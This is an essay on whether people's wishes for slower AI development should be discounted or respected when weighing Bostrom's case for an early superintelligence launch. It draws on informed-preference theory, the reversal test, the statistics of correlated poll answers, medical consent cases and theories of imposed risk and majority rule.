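The wish's effect on the best launch date depends on whether it can benefit someone who dies before it comes true. In the example where the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using Bostrom's death rate, a person who cares only about her expected years should wait eight months. If humanity's survival is worth as much to her as 140 years of her own life, and counts even if she dies before the launch, she should wait about a year and five months. If it is worth as much as 1,400 years, she should wait about seven years. But if humanity's survival benefits her only if she lives to see it, the best wait is less than a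 year however much she cares, because she would lose that benefit too by dying before the launch.

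## Should uninformed preferences be discounted?

Someone who wants slower AI for humanity's sake may be wrong about how likely AI is to end humanity. An advocate of speed could argue that this person would want something else if they knew the facts, so their present wish should count for little. But only some of the reasons Bostrom gives for a gap between people's stated preferences and their interests involve mistakes.

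| Why a wish may differ from a person's interests | Example | Should we discount the wish? |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the risks or benefits of AI | She thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone | Only if the evidence is against her |
| Beliefs about exotic matters, such as theology | She expects an afterlife | Only if we can show she is wrong, which is hard |
| Concern for relatives and friends | She wants a later launch for her grandson's sake | No |
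| Concern for future generations | She wants humanity to outlast her | No |
| A desire for glory, profit or influence | She wants to be the engineer who builds it first | No, but it says little about what is good for others |
| Misunderstanding her own interests | At 85, she thinks a ten-year delay would cost her nothing | Yes |
| Social pressure | She says "too fast" because her friends do | Discount the answer, since it isn't her real wish |

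A grandmother would probably still want her grandson to be safe however much she learned about AI, and that wish isn't an error. Social pressure can also push people's answers in either direction. A teacher may feel that "too fast" is the respectable answer, while an AI company employee may feel the opposite.

### Preferences without the mistakes

The economist John Harsanyi thought we should correct people's preferences before counting them. His *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* distinguishes manifest preferences, which people show in their behaviour, from true preferences. Manifest preferences may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are informed preferences formed in a good state of mind for making a choice.

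Harsanyi's later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B. B doesn't work against his type of pneumonia, but medicine A would cure him. Harsanyi says that Ron's actual preference is for B and his informed preference is for A. A doctor who gives him A is still going by what Ron wants, because he asked for B only in order to recover.

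The philosopher Richard Brandt asked in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) which desires a person would keep if she repeatedly and vividly called the relevant information to mind. A fear of all dogs that began with one bite in childhood might not last. He counted only information that science and public evidence supported at the time, so he did not require anyone to know everything.

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. According to Railton, a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

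An advocate of faster AI could say that the public is like Ron. People want long and healthy lives, and they ask for slower AI because they don't know that slowing down is the wrong medicine. On this view, speeding up AI would give them what they really want.

But informed people do not always choose the longer or more comfortable life. Harsanyi mentions that Sigmund Freud refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he preferred to think clearly, even in torment. Freud knew what the drugs would do, and someone could likewise understand everything about AI and still turn down a chance of living for centuries.

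In Harsanyi's account, a person's preferences depend on both her values and her beliefs. Someone choosing between two concerts considers what she values in music and what she believes each concert will offer. Learning more about the concerts could correct her beliefs, but it couldn't show that she is wrong to prefer Bach. A wish about the pace of AI also combines values, such as how much a person wants extra years of life, with beliefs, such as how dangerous she thinks AI is. An advocate of speed who accepts Harsanyi's theory may therefore correct people's beliefs about AI, but not their values.

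Harsanyi makes one exception, for wishes that come from malice, envy or resentment, which he would give no weight even if people would still hold them when fully informed. That would exclude someone who wanted to slow AI down just to spite the rich, but not Mira, the participant in the British focus group who said that only billionaires would benefit, because she was predicting who would gain.

### Can a better-informed self speak for the actual one?

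In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubted that anyone could be as fully informed as these theories require. To compare two lives properly, a person would have to know what each is like from the inside. But some ways of life depend on not knowing the alternatives. Someone who has tried every way of living can't also know what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community and never imagine leaving.

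Sobel also worried that a fully informed self might look down on the actual person's life, much as we might dread living with severe brain damage. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to correct people's wishes about AI. Suppose a woman's ideal adviser knows from experience what a thousand years of perfect health are like. Forty ordinary years might seem so poor by comparison that the adviser would risk them on very bad odds, even though the woman herself may be quite happy with them.

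Connie Rosati objected in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that full information might change a person's character. A gentle man who vividly understood every cruelty in history might become bitter. The gentle man could reasonably ask why the bitter man he would become should decide what is good for him.

Railton's version of the theory avoids part of the problem, because his informed Lonnie advises the actual Lonnie in his situation rather than choosing for himself. A simpler reply is that people rarely need full information. Ron needs to learn only one fact about pneumonia, and he will be the same man afterwards. A woman who thought the risk from AI was 50% and learns that it is 5% is also still the same person.

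This reply works for beliefs about risk, but not for the claim that people would want to live to 1,000 if they knew what it was like, because nobody can tell them.

### Cake, fruit and coffee mugs

Economists who try to correct people's preferences also face the problem that people may have no settled preference to uncover. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted about $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at only $3.12. It is hard to say which price is mistaken, even though being given a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly.

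Some economists try to "purify" preferences by working out what people would choose if they reasoned perfectly. Infante and his colleagues object that this treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They see no reason in psychology to believe that such an agent exists.

They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But his values may not determine how much pleasure he should give up for better health. If so, he could take whichever is displayed more prominently, just as Joe does, without making a mistake.

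Some opinions about the pace of AI may be like Joe's. Some people in the poll by America's New Majority Project came to favour speed after considering the threat of Chinese leadership. They may have learned something that mattered to them, or they may have no settled view, in which case better information would not reveal which of their two answers was the real one.

Hausman, whose work Infante and his colleagues criticise, replied with the example of a woman who sometimes binges on sugar. She cares about her health and regrets each binge. We can tell from her other wishes what she would do if she were more rational, without supposing that there is a rational agent inside her. *The econ within or the econ above* develops a similar defence, in which being rational means having beliefs, wishes and intentions that fit together. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged in their rejoinder,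 *‘On the Econ within’*, that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they had attacked.

Infante and colleagues also accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity because the price plans are complicated. A false belief about the risk from AI is a mistake of this kind, since there is a fact to get wrong. Hesitating over whether an extra thousand years of life is worth a 10% risk of death is more like choosing between cake and fruit, where there is no such fact.

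### Changing one belief

Correcting a person's beliefs can change when she should want AI launched, even if her values stay the same. Suppose she has 40 years left without AI, cares only about her expected years of life and thinks the risk of catastrophe falls by a tenth each year. In Bostrom's model, she should want to launch AI immediately if she thinks today's risk is 5%, but to wait a little over nine years if she thinks it is 50%.

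The table shows how many years she could expect to live under three plans.

| Plan | If the risk today is 5% | If the risk today is 50% | If each figure is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | 1,330 | 700 | 1,015 |
| Wait 3.7 years | 1,237 | 848 | 1,042 |
| Wait 9.4 years | 1,095 | 910 | 1,002 |

She loses about as much from either error. If the risk is really 5% and she waits 9.4 years, she loses 235 expected years. If it is really 50% and she launches at once, she loses 210.

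A person who says "too fast" because she fears a 50% risk from AI might be persuaded that it is 5%. Another who says "about right" because she has never thought about extinction might learn that the median AI researcher gives it a 10% chance, and start to want a delay. Expert estimates of the danger cover this whole range and more, so advising either of them to consult the experts does not determine which way she should change her mind.

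If she can't decide which experts to believe and gives the two figures equal weight, her best plan is to wait 3.7 years. She should launch at once only if she thinks the 50% estimate has less than about a 30% chance of being right. If we use the world's actual death rate instead of Bostrom's, that chance would have to be below about 3%. So an advocate of speed can't make the case just by showing that the pessimists are probably wrong.

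She also needs to know how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Barnett and Bostrom disagree about that, and they have no agreed fact that would settle it.

Brandt's restriction to currently available information does not help here, because two people could study all of it and still reach very different estimates. Harsanyi thought political disagreements among people of goodwill come mostly from different judgements about the future effects of policies. Disagreement about the pace of AI seems to be a clear case. His theory requires us to correct people's beliefs, but we don't know which beliefs are right.

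### Discounting wishes for faster AI

If ignorance is a reason to discount a wish for slower AI, it is also a reason to discount a wish for faster AI. In the AP-NORC poll, "too fast" beat "too slow" by eight to one, and halving the weight of every answer leaves that ratio unchanged. To make the two sides equal, someone would have to show that people who want faster AI are so much better informed that each of their answers deserves eight times the weight.

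The evidence doesn't support anything like that, since even AI researchers were evenly divided in 2024 between wanting slower and faster progress.

The biases in people's judgement don't all favour caution either. A list that Infante and colleagues quote from Hausman's work includes status quo bias, which would make people wary of AI, but also overconfidence and exaggerated optimism, which would make them too eager for it. Conformity could do either, depending on their friends' views.

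Advocates' estimates deserve the same scrutiny. The 1,400-year life in Bostrom's model depends on a death rate that no population has ever sustained, and his figure for risk aversion comes from health economics, which mostly deals with lives of ordinary length. It is odd to dismiss people's views on the pace of AI as uninformed while using their attitudes to ordinary risks to estimate how much they would value a 1,400-year life.

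However, we can check an argument, unlike a wish, without knowing who made it. Bostrom mentions in his note that some people want faster AI for glory, profit or influence. Even if he were one of them, that wouldn't affect whether his arithmetic is right. He also works out the best launch date for initial risks from 1% to 99%, so a critic can't dismiss those results by saying that he underestimates the danger. But she can question the assumptions he holds fixed, such as the claim that everyone alive would receive the treatment.

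### The reversal test

Advocates of faster AI may suspect that people want slower AI only because they dislike change. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are.

One of their examples concerns electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of customers with a reliable supply and 58% of those with an unreliable one chose to keep what they had. Fewer than 6% of each group chose what the other group had. It is hard to believe that the two groups' needs differed so much.

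Bostrom and Ord were answering people who thought it would be bad to make humans more intelligent, even by a medically safe method. They suggested asking these people whether it would be good to make humans less intelligent. The Effective Altruism Forum's *The reversal test* quotes them as saying that anyone who thinks both changes would be bad has to explain why. The Alignment Forum's entry *reversal test* quotes their reason, that very few of the possible levels of intelligence can be the best one, so it would be surprising if we were already there.

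Under the test, people who say the pace of AI is about right need to explain why, since they presumably think both faster and slower development would be worse. People who say "too fast" don't think the present pace is best, so the test gives no reason to suspect them of status quo bias about pace.

An advocate of speed could apply the test to how capable AI is, instead of how fast it is developing. If someone wants AI to stay exactly as capable as it is today, the advocate could ask why the best level should be the one that companies happened to reach in 2026. That person could answer that people have already adjusted to today's chatbots, so taking them away would be disruptive, while much more capable systems might kill everyone. This is a reasonable answer, and Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often meet the challenge. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias,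 and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that Bostrom and Ord overlooked one way to meet it, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think.

Status quo bias might still affect wishes about AI in another way. People are used to deaths from ageing and may give them less weight than the deaths a launch might cause. Bostrom and Ord mention a study in which doctors' and patients' preferences between surgery and radiation for lung cancer changed markedly depending on whether the researchers described the results as chances of survival or of death. Since Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery, people's views on a launch may be just as sensitive to how it is described.

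A pollster could test for this by dividing people into two groups. The first group would imagine having 40 years left and decide whether to accept a 10% risk of dying now in exchange for a life of 1,400 years. The second would imagine already expecting to live 1,400 years and decide whether to accept a 10% risk of dying now to avoid losing all but 40 of them. Both groups would have the same two options, so if many more people in the second group accepted the risk, their starting point would be influencing their answers.

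Even that result would show only that people's answers were inconsistent, as with the coffee mugs, and not that the cautious answer was the mistaken one. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their opponents could accuse them of a bias in favour of the new.

### How much should a poll change someone's mind?

Someone who treats wishes as evidence should weigh a poll by how reliable people's answers are and whether people tend to make the same mistakes.

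Suppose she is undecided about whether slower AI would be better for most people alive. She thinks each person has a 60% chance of answering "too fast" if it would be, and a 40% chance if it would not. Hearing one person say "too fast" multiplies the odds by 60/40, or 1.5, and moves her from 50% to 60%. If six out of ten people say "too fast", the two extra answers on that side multiply the odds by 1.5<sup>2</sup>, or 2.25, and she should be about 69% confident. If 600 out of a thousand say it, there are 200 extra answers, and she should be practically certain.

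No opinion poll could justify that much confidence. The calculation assumes that people make their mistakes independently, but millions of them have followed the same news stories and seen the same films, so if one person has been misled, many others probably have too.

Statisticians have a rough way to allow for this. If the correlation between any two people's answers is *ρ* (rho), then *n* answers are worth about

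*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 2,140 answers in the AP-NORC poll are worth about ten. Answers from all eight billion people alive would also be worth about ten. On these assumptions, a six-to-four split should move an undecided person to about 69%, however large the poll. If Bostrom's arguments had left her only 10% confident that slower AI would be better, it should move her to 20%.

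These numbers are only illustrative. If people's answers were no better than guesses, the poll should not change her view at all. It should change her view less if she has already read the warnings that worried everyone else, because otherwise she would count the same evidence twice. Experts' mistakes are correlated too, because AI researchers read the same papers and talk to each other, so a survey of a thousand researchers provides far less evidence than a thousand independent opinions would.

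Shared mistakes matter most when everyone is judging the same fact, such as the probability that AI will kill everyone. They matter less when people report their own values, which can differ without anyone being wrong. A nurse may know nothing about how companies train AI systems, but she knows better than any AI researcher how much she wants to see her children grow up.

She may know less about how she would value a much longer life. Harsanyi describes a man who drinks coffee every morning because he has always enjoyed it, although he has hardly tried anything else. He knows that he likes coffee, but not whether it is the best drink for him. Everyone, including Bostrom, is in a similar position about living for centuries.

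People know more about their own lives than about AI. A poll showing that a third of Americans see a high risk of extinction should therefore do little to change someone's estimate of that risk. A poll on how much risk people would take for twenty more healthy years should have a much larger effect on the figures for discounting and risk aversion in Bostrom's model. Pollsters have mostly asked the first kind of question.

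### A wish for slower AI after correction

People could still want different things even if experts someday agreed that a launch would carry a 15% risk and everyone believed them. Suppose two women each have 40 years left and expect the risk to fall by a tenth a year. One cares only about her own expected years, so she should want to launch at once. The other also values humanity's survival, whether or not she lives to see it, as much as 1,400 years of her own life, so she should want to wait four years.

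No fact about AI would show that the second woman is mistaken. The same is true of someone who wants a delay for her children's sake, who dislikes gambling with her life even at good odds, or who wants her town to change gradually. Any of these people could have their false beliefs about AI corrected and still want it to be developed more slowly.

If advanced AI could prevent most deaths, people who think a delay does no harm would be wrong. They would have to weigh the deaths during the delay, and some of them would probably accept a faster pace. Others would learn that the risk was higher than they had thought and want a longer delay.

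It is harder to say whether we should correct the belief that only the rich will benefit. An AI researcher may know whether a treatment for ageing is possible, but who gets it will depend on prices, governments and health insurance. Someone who has been unable to afford a dentist for years may judge that as well as the researcher can.

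## May a risk be taken on behalf of people who say no?

In 1993 a 68-year-old patient at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital in England, developed gangrene in his foot. A surgeon gave him a 15% chance of surviving without an amputation. He had paranoid schizophrenia and believed he was a famous doctor, but he understood what the surgeon told him and refused the operation. He recovered with other treatment. When the hospital would not rule out a future amputation, he went to court, and in *Re C* (1994) the judge ordered doctors not to amputate without his written consent. The judge based the decision on whether the man could understand and weigh the information, not on whether amputation would be good for him.

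If wishes have authority in this sense, a calculation showing that faster AI would benefit people does not give anyone permission to go ahead. Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom's surgery analogy left out the patient's preferences and was written as if a utilitarian planner should decide when to operate. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the tradeoffs can still help her choose. Similarly, he said, we can study how different launch dates would affect people without saying who should pick one.

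This is a good defence of doing the calculation, since a surgeon can tell a patient her chances without operating on her. But Bostrom added that the outcome will probably come from processes that are not fully legitimate, so the main question is how people might nudge it. A doctor who expected his hospital to operate on patients without asking them could likewise advise it on the best day to do so, but we would expect him to object as well.

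### One operation for everyone

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström compares him with Sam Altman deciding whether to release a new model, and points out that the driver at least asks his passengers.

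The example is unfair to advocates of speed, because they promise far more than five minutes. Suppose one passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the canal. She wants the driver to jump, while the healthy passengers want to wait. The driver can't respect everyone's choice, as a surgeon with a single patient can.

Requiring everyone to agree would not solve the problem. If the driver needs unanimous consent to jump, one healthy passenger can leave the sick one to die, but if he needs it to wait, the sick passenger can make all the others risk their lives. Häggström reports that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson found the same difficulty with large engineering projects. Giving every affected person a veto would in effect prohibit such projects. Hansson thinks anything less should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".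 Häggström concludes that the medical rule doesn't fit decisions of this size, and asks for democratic consent instead.

### Killing and failing to save

If the driver waits, the sick passenger dies of a heart attack, but if he jumps and crashes, he kills the others. Many philosophers think this difference matters. In *Killing and Letting Die* (1985), Philippa Foot imagined rescuers rushing to save five people from a rising tide. They may drive past one person who also needs help, because the five would die if the rescuers stopped. But they may not drive over a man trapped on the road to reach the five.

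A failed launch would kill people, while a delay would let people die of causes that AI might have prevented. If we count only deaths and treat killing and letting die as equally bad, a year's delay that lets 62 million people die is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of killing all eight billion people by about 0.8 percentage points. If killing someone is ten times as bad as letting someone die, a reduction of 0.08 points is enough.

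Readers of Bostrom's paper disagreed about whether delaying AI harms people or only fails to save them. One commenter said that if he got cancer and someone stopped the cure from arriving in time, that person would have harmed him. Another replied that patients don't sue a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure, or an agency that turns down her grant application, but they do sue a factory whose pollution gave them cancer. The first commenter replied with the example of someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head to prevent an operation. He thought a government that forces companies to pause is more like the gunman than the retiring scientist.

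The gunman example shows that blocking a rescue can be much worse than declining to attempt one. A company that delays its own launch is therefore in a different position from a government that stops the launch. But the surgeon endangers nobody else. If his method had a one-in-five chance of blowing up the hospital, the other patients could stop him without wronging his patient. Likewise, in Foot's example, a bystander could block the road to protect the trapped man, even though the five would drown.

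Whether a government wrongs dying people by slowing AI therefore depends on whether a launch would wrong everyone else. A third commenter similarly said that the cancer argument assumes the cure has no serious side effects for other people. The advocate of speed accepted that his case depended largely on the risk being low.

### When may someone impose a risk?

Nobody could live without imposing some risk on others. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. A theory of imposed risk has to explain why crossing the street is permissible when the driver's jumping the bridge is not.

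One answer is that we may expose a person to a risk if it improves her prospects overall. If the choice is between launching AI today at a 20% risk and never launching it, launching passes this test for almost everyone on Bostrom's assumptions, because someone who expects to live 10 or 60 more years could expect 1,120 instead. But suppose waiting a year would lower the risk to 18%. With the constant death rates in Bostrom's model, launching today would cut about 10 expected years from someone with 60 years left, while waiting would cut about 80 from someone with ten years left. This account supports launching eventually, but no single date is best for everyone.

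T. M. Scanlon offered a way to settle such conflicts in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He held that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is open to reasonable rejection by somebody. On his view, we compare people's objections one at a time and don't add them together. In his example, Jones, a technician at a television station, is receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we must rescue Jones however many people are watching, because no single viewer has an objection as serious as his.

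Johann Frick applied this approach to risk in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He imagined a million children who will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. The other would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. About a thousand children would die with the riskier vaccine, but Frick thinks we may choose it because we can justify it to every child in terms of that child's own prospects.

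Applied to AI, this reasoning can favour haste. Suppose that for every sick person with ten years left, there are 20 healthier people with 60. If everyone waits a year, the healthier people together gain about 200 expected years and the sick person loses 80, so a utilitarian would wait. But if we compare objections one at a time, the sick person's objection to waiting is about eight times as strong as any healthier person's objection to going ahead. Scanlon could, however, give more weight to an objection to being killed than to an objection to not being saved, which might reverse the result.

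Neither account requires anyone to actually agree. If a woman refused the launch, a follower of Frick could still reply that it was justifiable to her. People who think her refusal should count for more usually say she has a right not to be exposed to the risk.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick could not say how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before the act itself counts as a violation. He did think that people who forbid an epileptic to drive in order to protect themselves should compensate him, since driving is an ordinary part of life, but that they would owe nothing to a man they stopped from playing Russian roulette on others. Bostrom says that superintelligence is more like surgery than Russian roulette, because we are all dying anyway. But that can't be the only difference that matters, because forcing a dying man to play Russian roulette would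 be wrong even if surviving would cure him.

Hansson's account allows for everyday risks. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), he argued that a person's right not to be put at risk is overridden if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger each other, but they all get to travel. With AI, a few companies would create a risk for everyone. Bostrom notes that the people who carry out a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory, and that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others. He leaves such questions outside his paper, but they would be central for Hansson. A company might partly answer Hansson's objection, without slowing down, by giving everyone a binding guarantee of access to the new medicine.

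Any limit on acceptable risk also has to apply to all releases combined. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance that AI causes human extinction in return for its benefits. Häggström warns that if each company applied such a limit to each new model, the risks would accumulate. After 35 releases at 2% each, the chance of extinction would be just over 50%.

### Killing 97% of people

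In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone raises life expectancy. In a note, he says the catastrophe risk could also stand for the expected share of people a launch would kill. One reader pointed out that this implies a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years would also raise life expectancy.

| Choice | People killed by the launch | Expected life-years for people alive today | Chance that anyone survives the launch |
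|---|---|---|---|
| Never launch | None | 320 billion | No launch |
| Launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone | 8 billion or none | 336 billion | 3% |
| Launch that is certain to kill 97% | 7.76 billion | 336 billion | 100% |

The reader thought that almost everyone would find the last option horrifying, and that the all-or-nothing launch was even worse because it would probably leave nobody to carry on human life. Anyone who rejects the certain killing should therefore reject the gamble too.

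Bostrom replied that his simplest model shows under what conditions life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable, and that his later models are more cautious. The reader answered that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, someone who counts only expected years would do best to launch when it reaches 32%. In expected deaths, taking that risk is equivalent to killing almost a third of humanity for certain so that the rest could live longer.

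Bostrom also argued for treating the cases differently. Even if a lottery gave everyone the same chance of being a victim, the survivors would end up vastly better off than the dead, whereas in the all-or-nothing gamble everyone shares the same fate. This difference makes the gamble fairer, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

His other reason was that killing people may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue. That difference might help to excuse a government that fails to stop a launch, but it does much less to excuse the company that carries it out. It also weakens the case against delay, since a government that slows AI could say it is only allowing people to die of old age.

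In the reader's example, the same total of 336 billion life-years could be 42 years for each of eight billion people, or 1,400 years for 240 million people and immediate death for everyone else. The total also doesn't reflect whether anyone agreed to the risk. If adults entered such a lottery freely, we might think them foolish, but nobody would have forced the risk on them.

### What may a majority decide?

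When people disagree about something they have to decide together, a vote at least gives each of them an equal say. Jeremy Waldron defended majority rule on roughly these grounds in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Voting seems a better way to settle the pace of AI than giving everyone a veto or leaving the decision to whoever builds the most powerful system first.

Still, most of us would not let two thrill-seekers in the taxi outvote a third passenger who didn't want to jump. Governments do impose small risks by majority vote, for example when they raise a speed limit, but citizens can usually reverse the decision if too many people die, which they could not do after extinction.

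A majority can also neglect the dying. Bostrom worries that the people with influence over a launch will always come from groups that are neither very old nor very sick and would rather wait for decades. After those decades, a new group with its own reasons for delay may have replaced them. People who lose a vote can normally hope to win a later one, but not if they die during the delay. A majority that chooses to wait could take the claims of the dying seriously by spending more on medical research, including specialised AI that doesn't require a full launch.

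Most of the people affected by a national vote on superintelligence would live in other countries. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, but a launch in the United States could kill people or cure their diseases anywhere in the world. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that if everyone a decision might affect should have a say in it, almost everyone in the world should have a vote on almost everything. No such vote exists, although *Full speed ahead!* calls for something close to it on superintelligence.

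A national majority probably has more authority to hold back its own companies than to let them launch. In the *Trail Smelter* case, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for smelter fumes that damaged farms in the United States. Americans had no similar claim to the smelter's metal. People in Nigeria could likewise object to an American launch that endangered them, but would have a weaker complaint if Americans decided not to build the technology at all. If Americans also used threats to stop Nigeria from building it, they would need a further justification.

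Bostrom fears that strict enforcement of a worldwide decision could lead towards global totalitarianism, while weak enforcement would leave development to the least cooperative countries. He is more hopeful about a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

### The freedom to innovate

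Matthew Barnett would start from a presumption that people should be free to innovate, because innovation has lifted billions out of poverty and lengthened lives, and because restrictions require coercion. He doubts humanity would have been better off if Britain had industrialised much more cautiously, and he knows of no clear historical case where a general policy of caution before a momentous change proved right.

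Few defenders of liberty have thought it includes a right to endanger other people. Mill, whom supporters of a patient's right to refuse often quote, wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that conduct falls outside the sphere of liberty when it creates a definite risk of damage to others. Barnett can reply that the risk from AI is too small or too speculative to count, and he does think extinction is very unlikely. But then his argument depends mostly on his estimate of the risk. Häggström, who puts the present risk well above 10%, thinks developers should have to show convincingly that a system is safe before they release it.

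History can't settle who should bear the burden of proof, because nobody would be alive to record a case where too little caution led to extinction. Britain could also correct many of the harms of industrialisation, for example by restricting child labour in factories. Barnett's presumption is more persuasive for chatbots and medical software, whose failures people can survive and fix, than for a system that might kill everyone.

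### Why a poll is not a vote

Even if a majority has the authority to slow AI down, it has to exercise that authority by making a decision. A person who tells a pollster that AI is developing "too fast" hasn't chosen a policy. She may not have heard the arguments on the other side, and she has no reason to expect her answer to have any effect. Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it well, but wrote in 2025 that neither condition held. If voters ranked AI last among their concerns, an election would give the winner little authority over it.

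Bostrom thinks a government pause is more likely to last too long if it results from a mass campaign that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. But officials who acted without consulting the public would have a weaker claim to be acting on the public's behalf. A vote on a pause with a fixed end date could reduce both problems.

Switzerland has held such votes on nuclear power. In 1990, about 55% of voters approved a ten-year moratorium on building new nuclear plants, while about 53% rejected a proposal to phase out nuclear power. In 2003, voters rejected an extension of the moratorium. The Swiss could vote separately on a pause and a phase-out, hear campaigns on both sides, and reconsider later.

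Polls can matter even when nobody has held a vote. In an emergency, doctors may usually treat an unconscious patient because they can presume she would agree. In 1979, a Canadian doctor gave a blood transfusion to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who carried a card refusing blood. He probably saved her life, but the courts ordered him to pay her $20,000 because the card meant he could not presume her consent.

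An advocate of speed might say that AI is a similar emergency, because people are dying every day and there is no practical way to ask everyone. The polls make it much harder to presume that Americans and Britons would agree to go faster. But the polls are less precise than the card, which stated exactly what the woman refused. Someone who answers "too fast" might still accept a launch after two more years of safety work.
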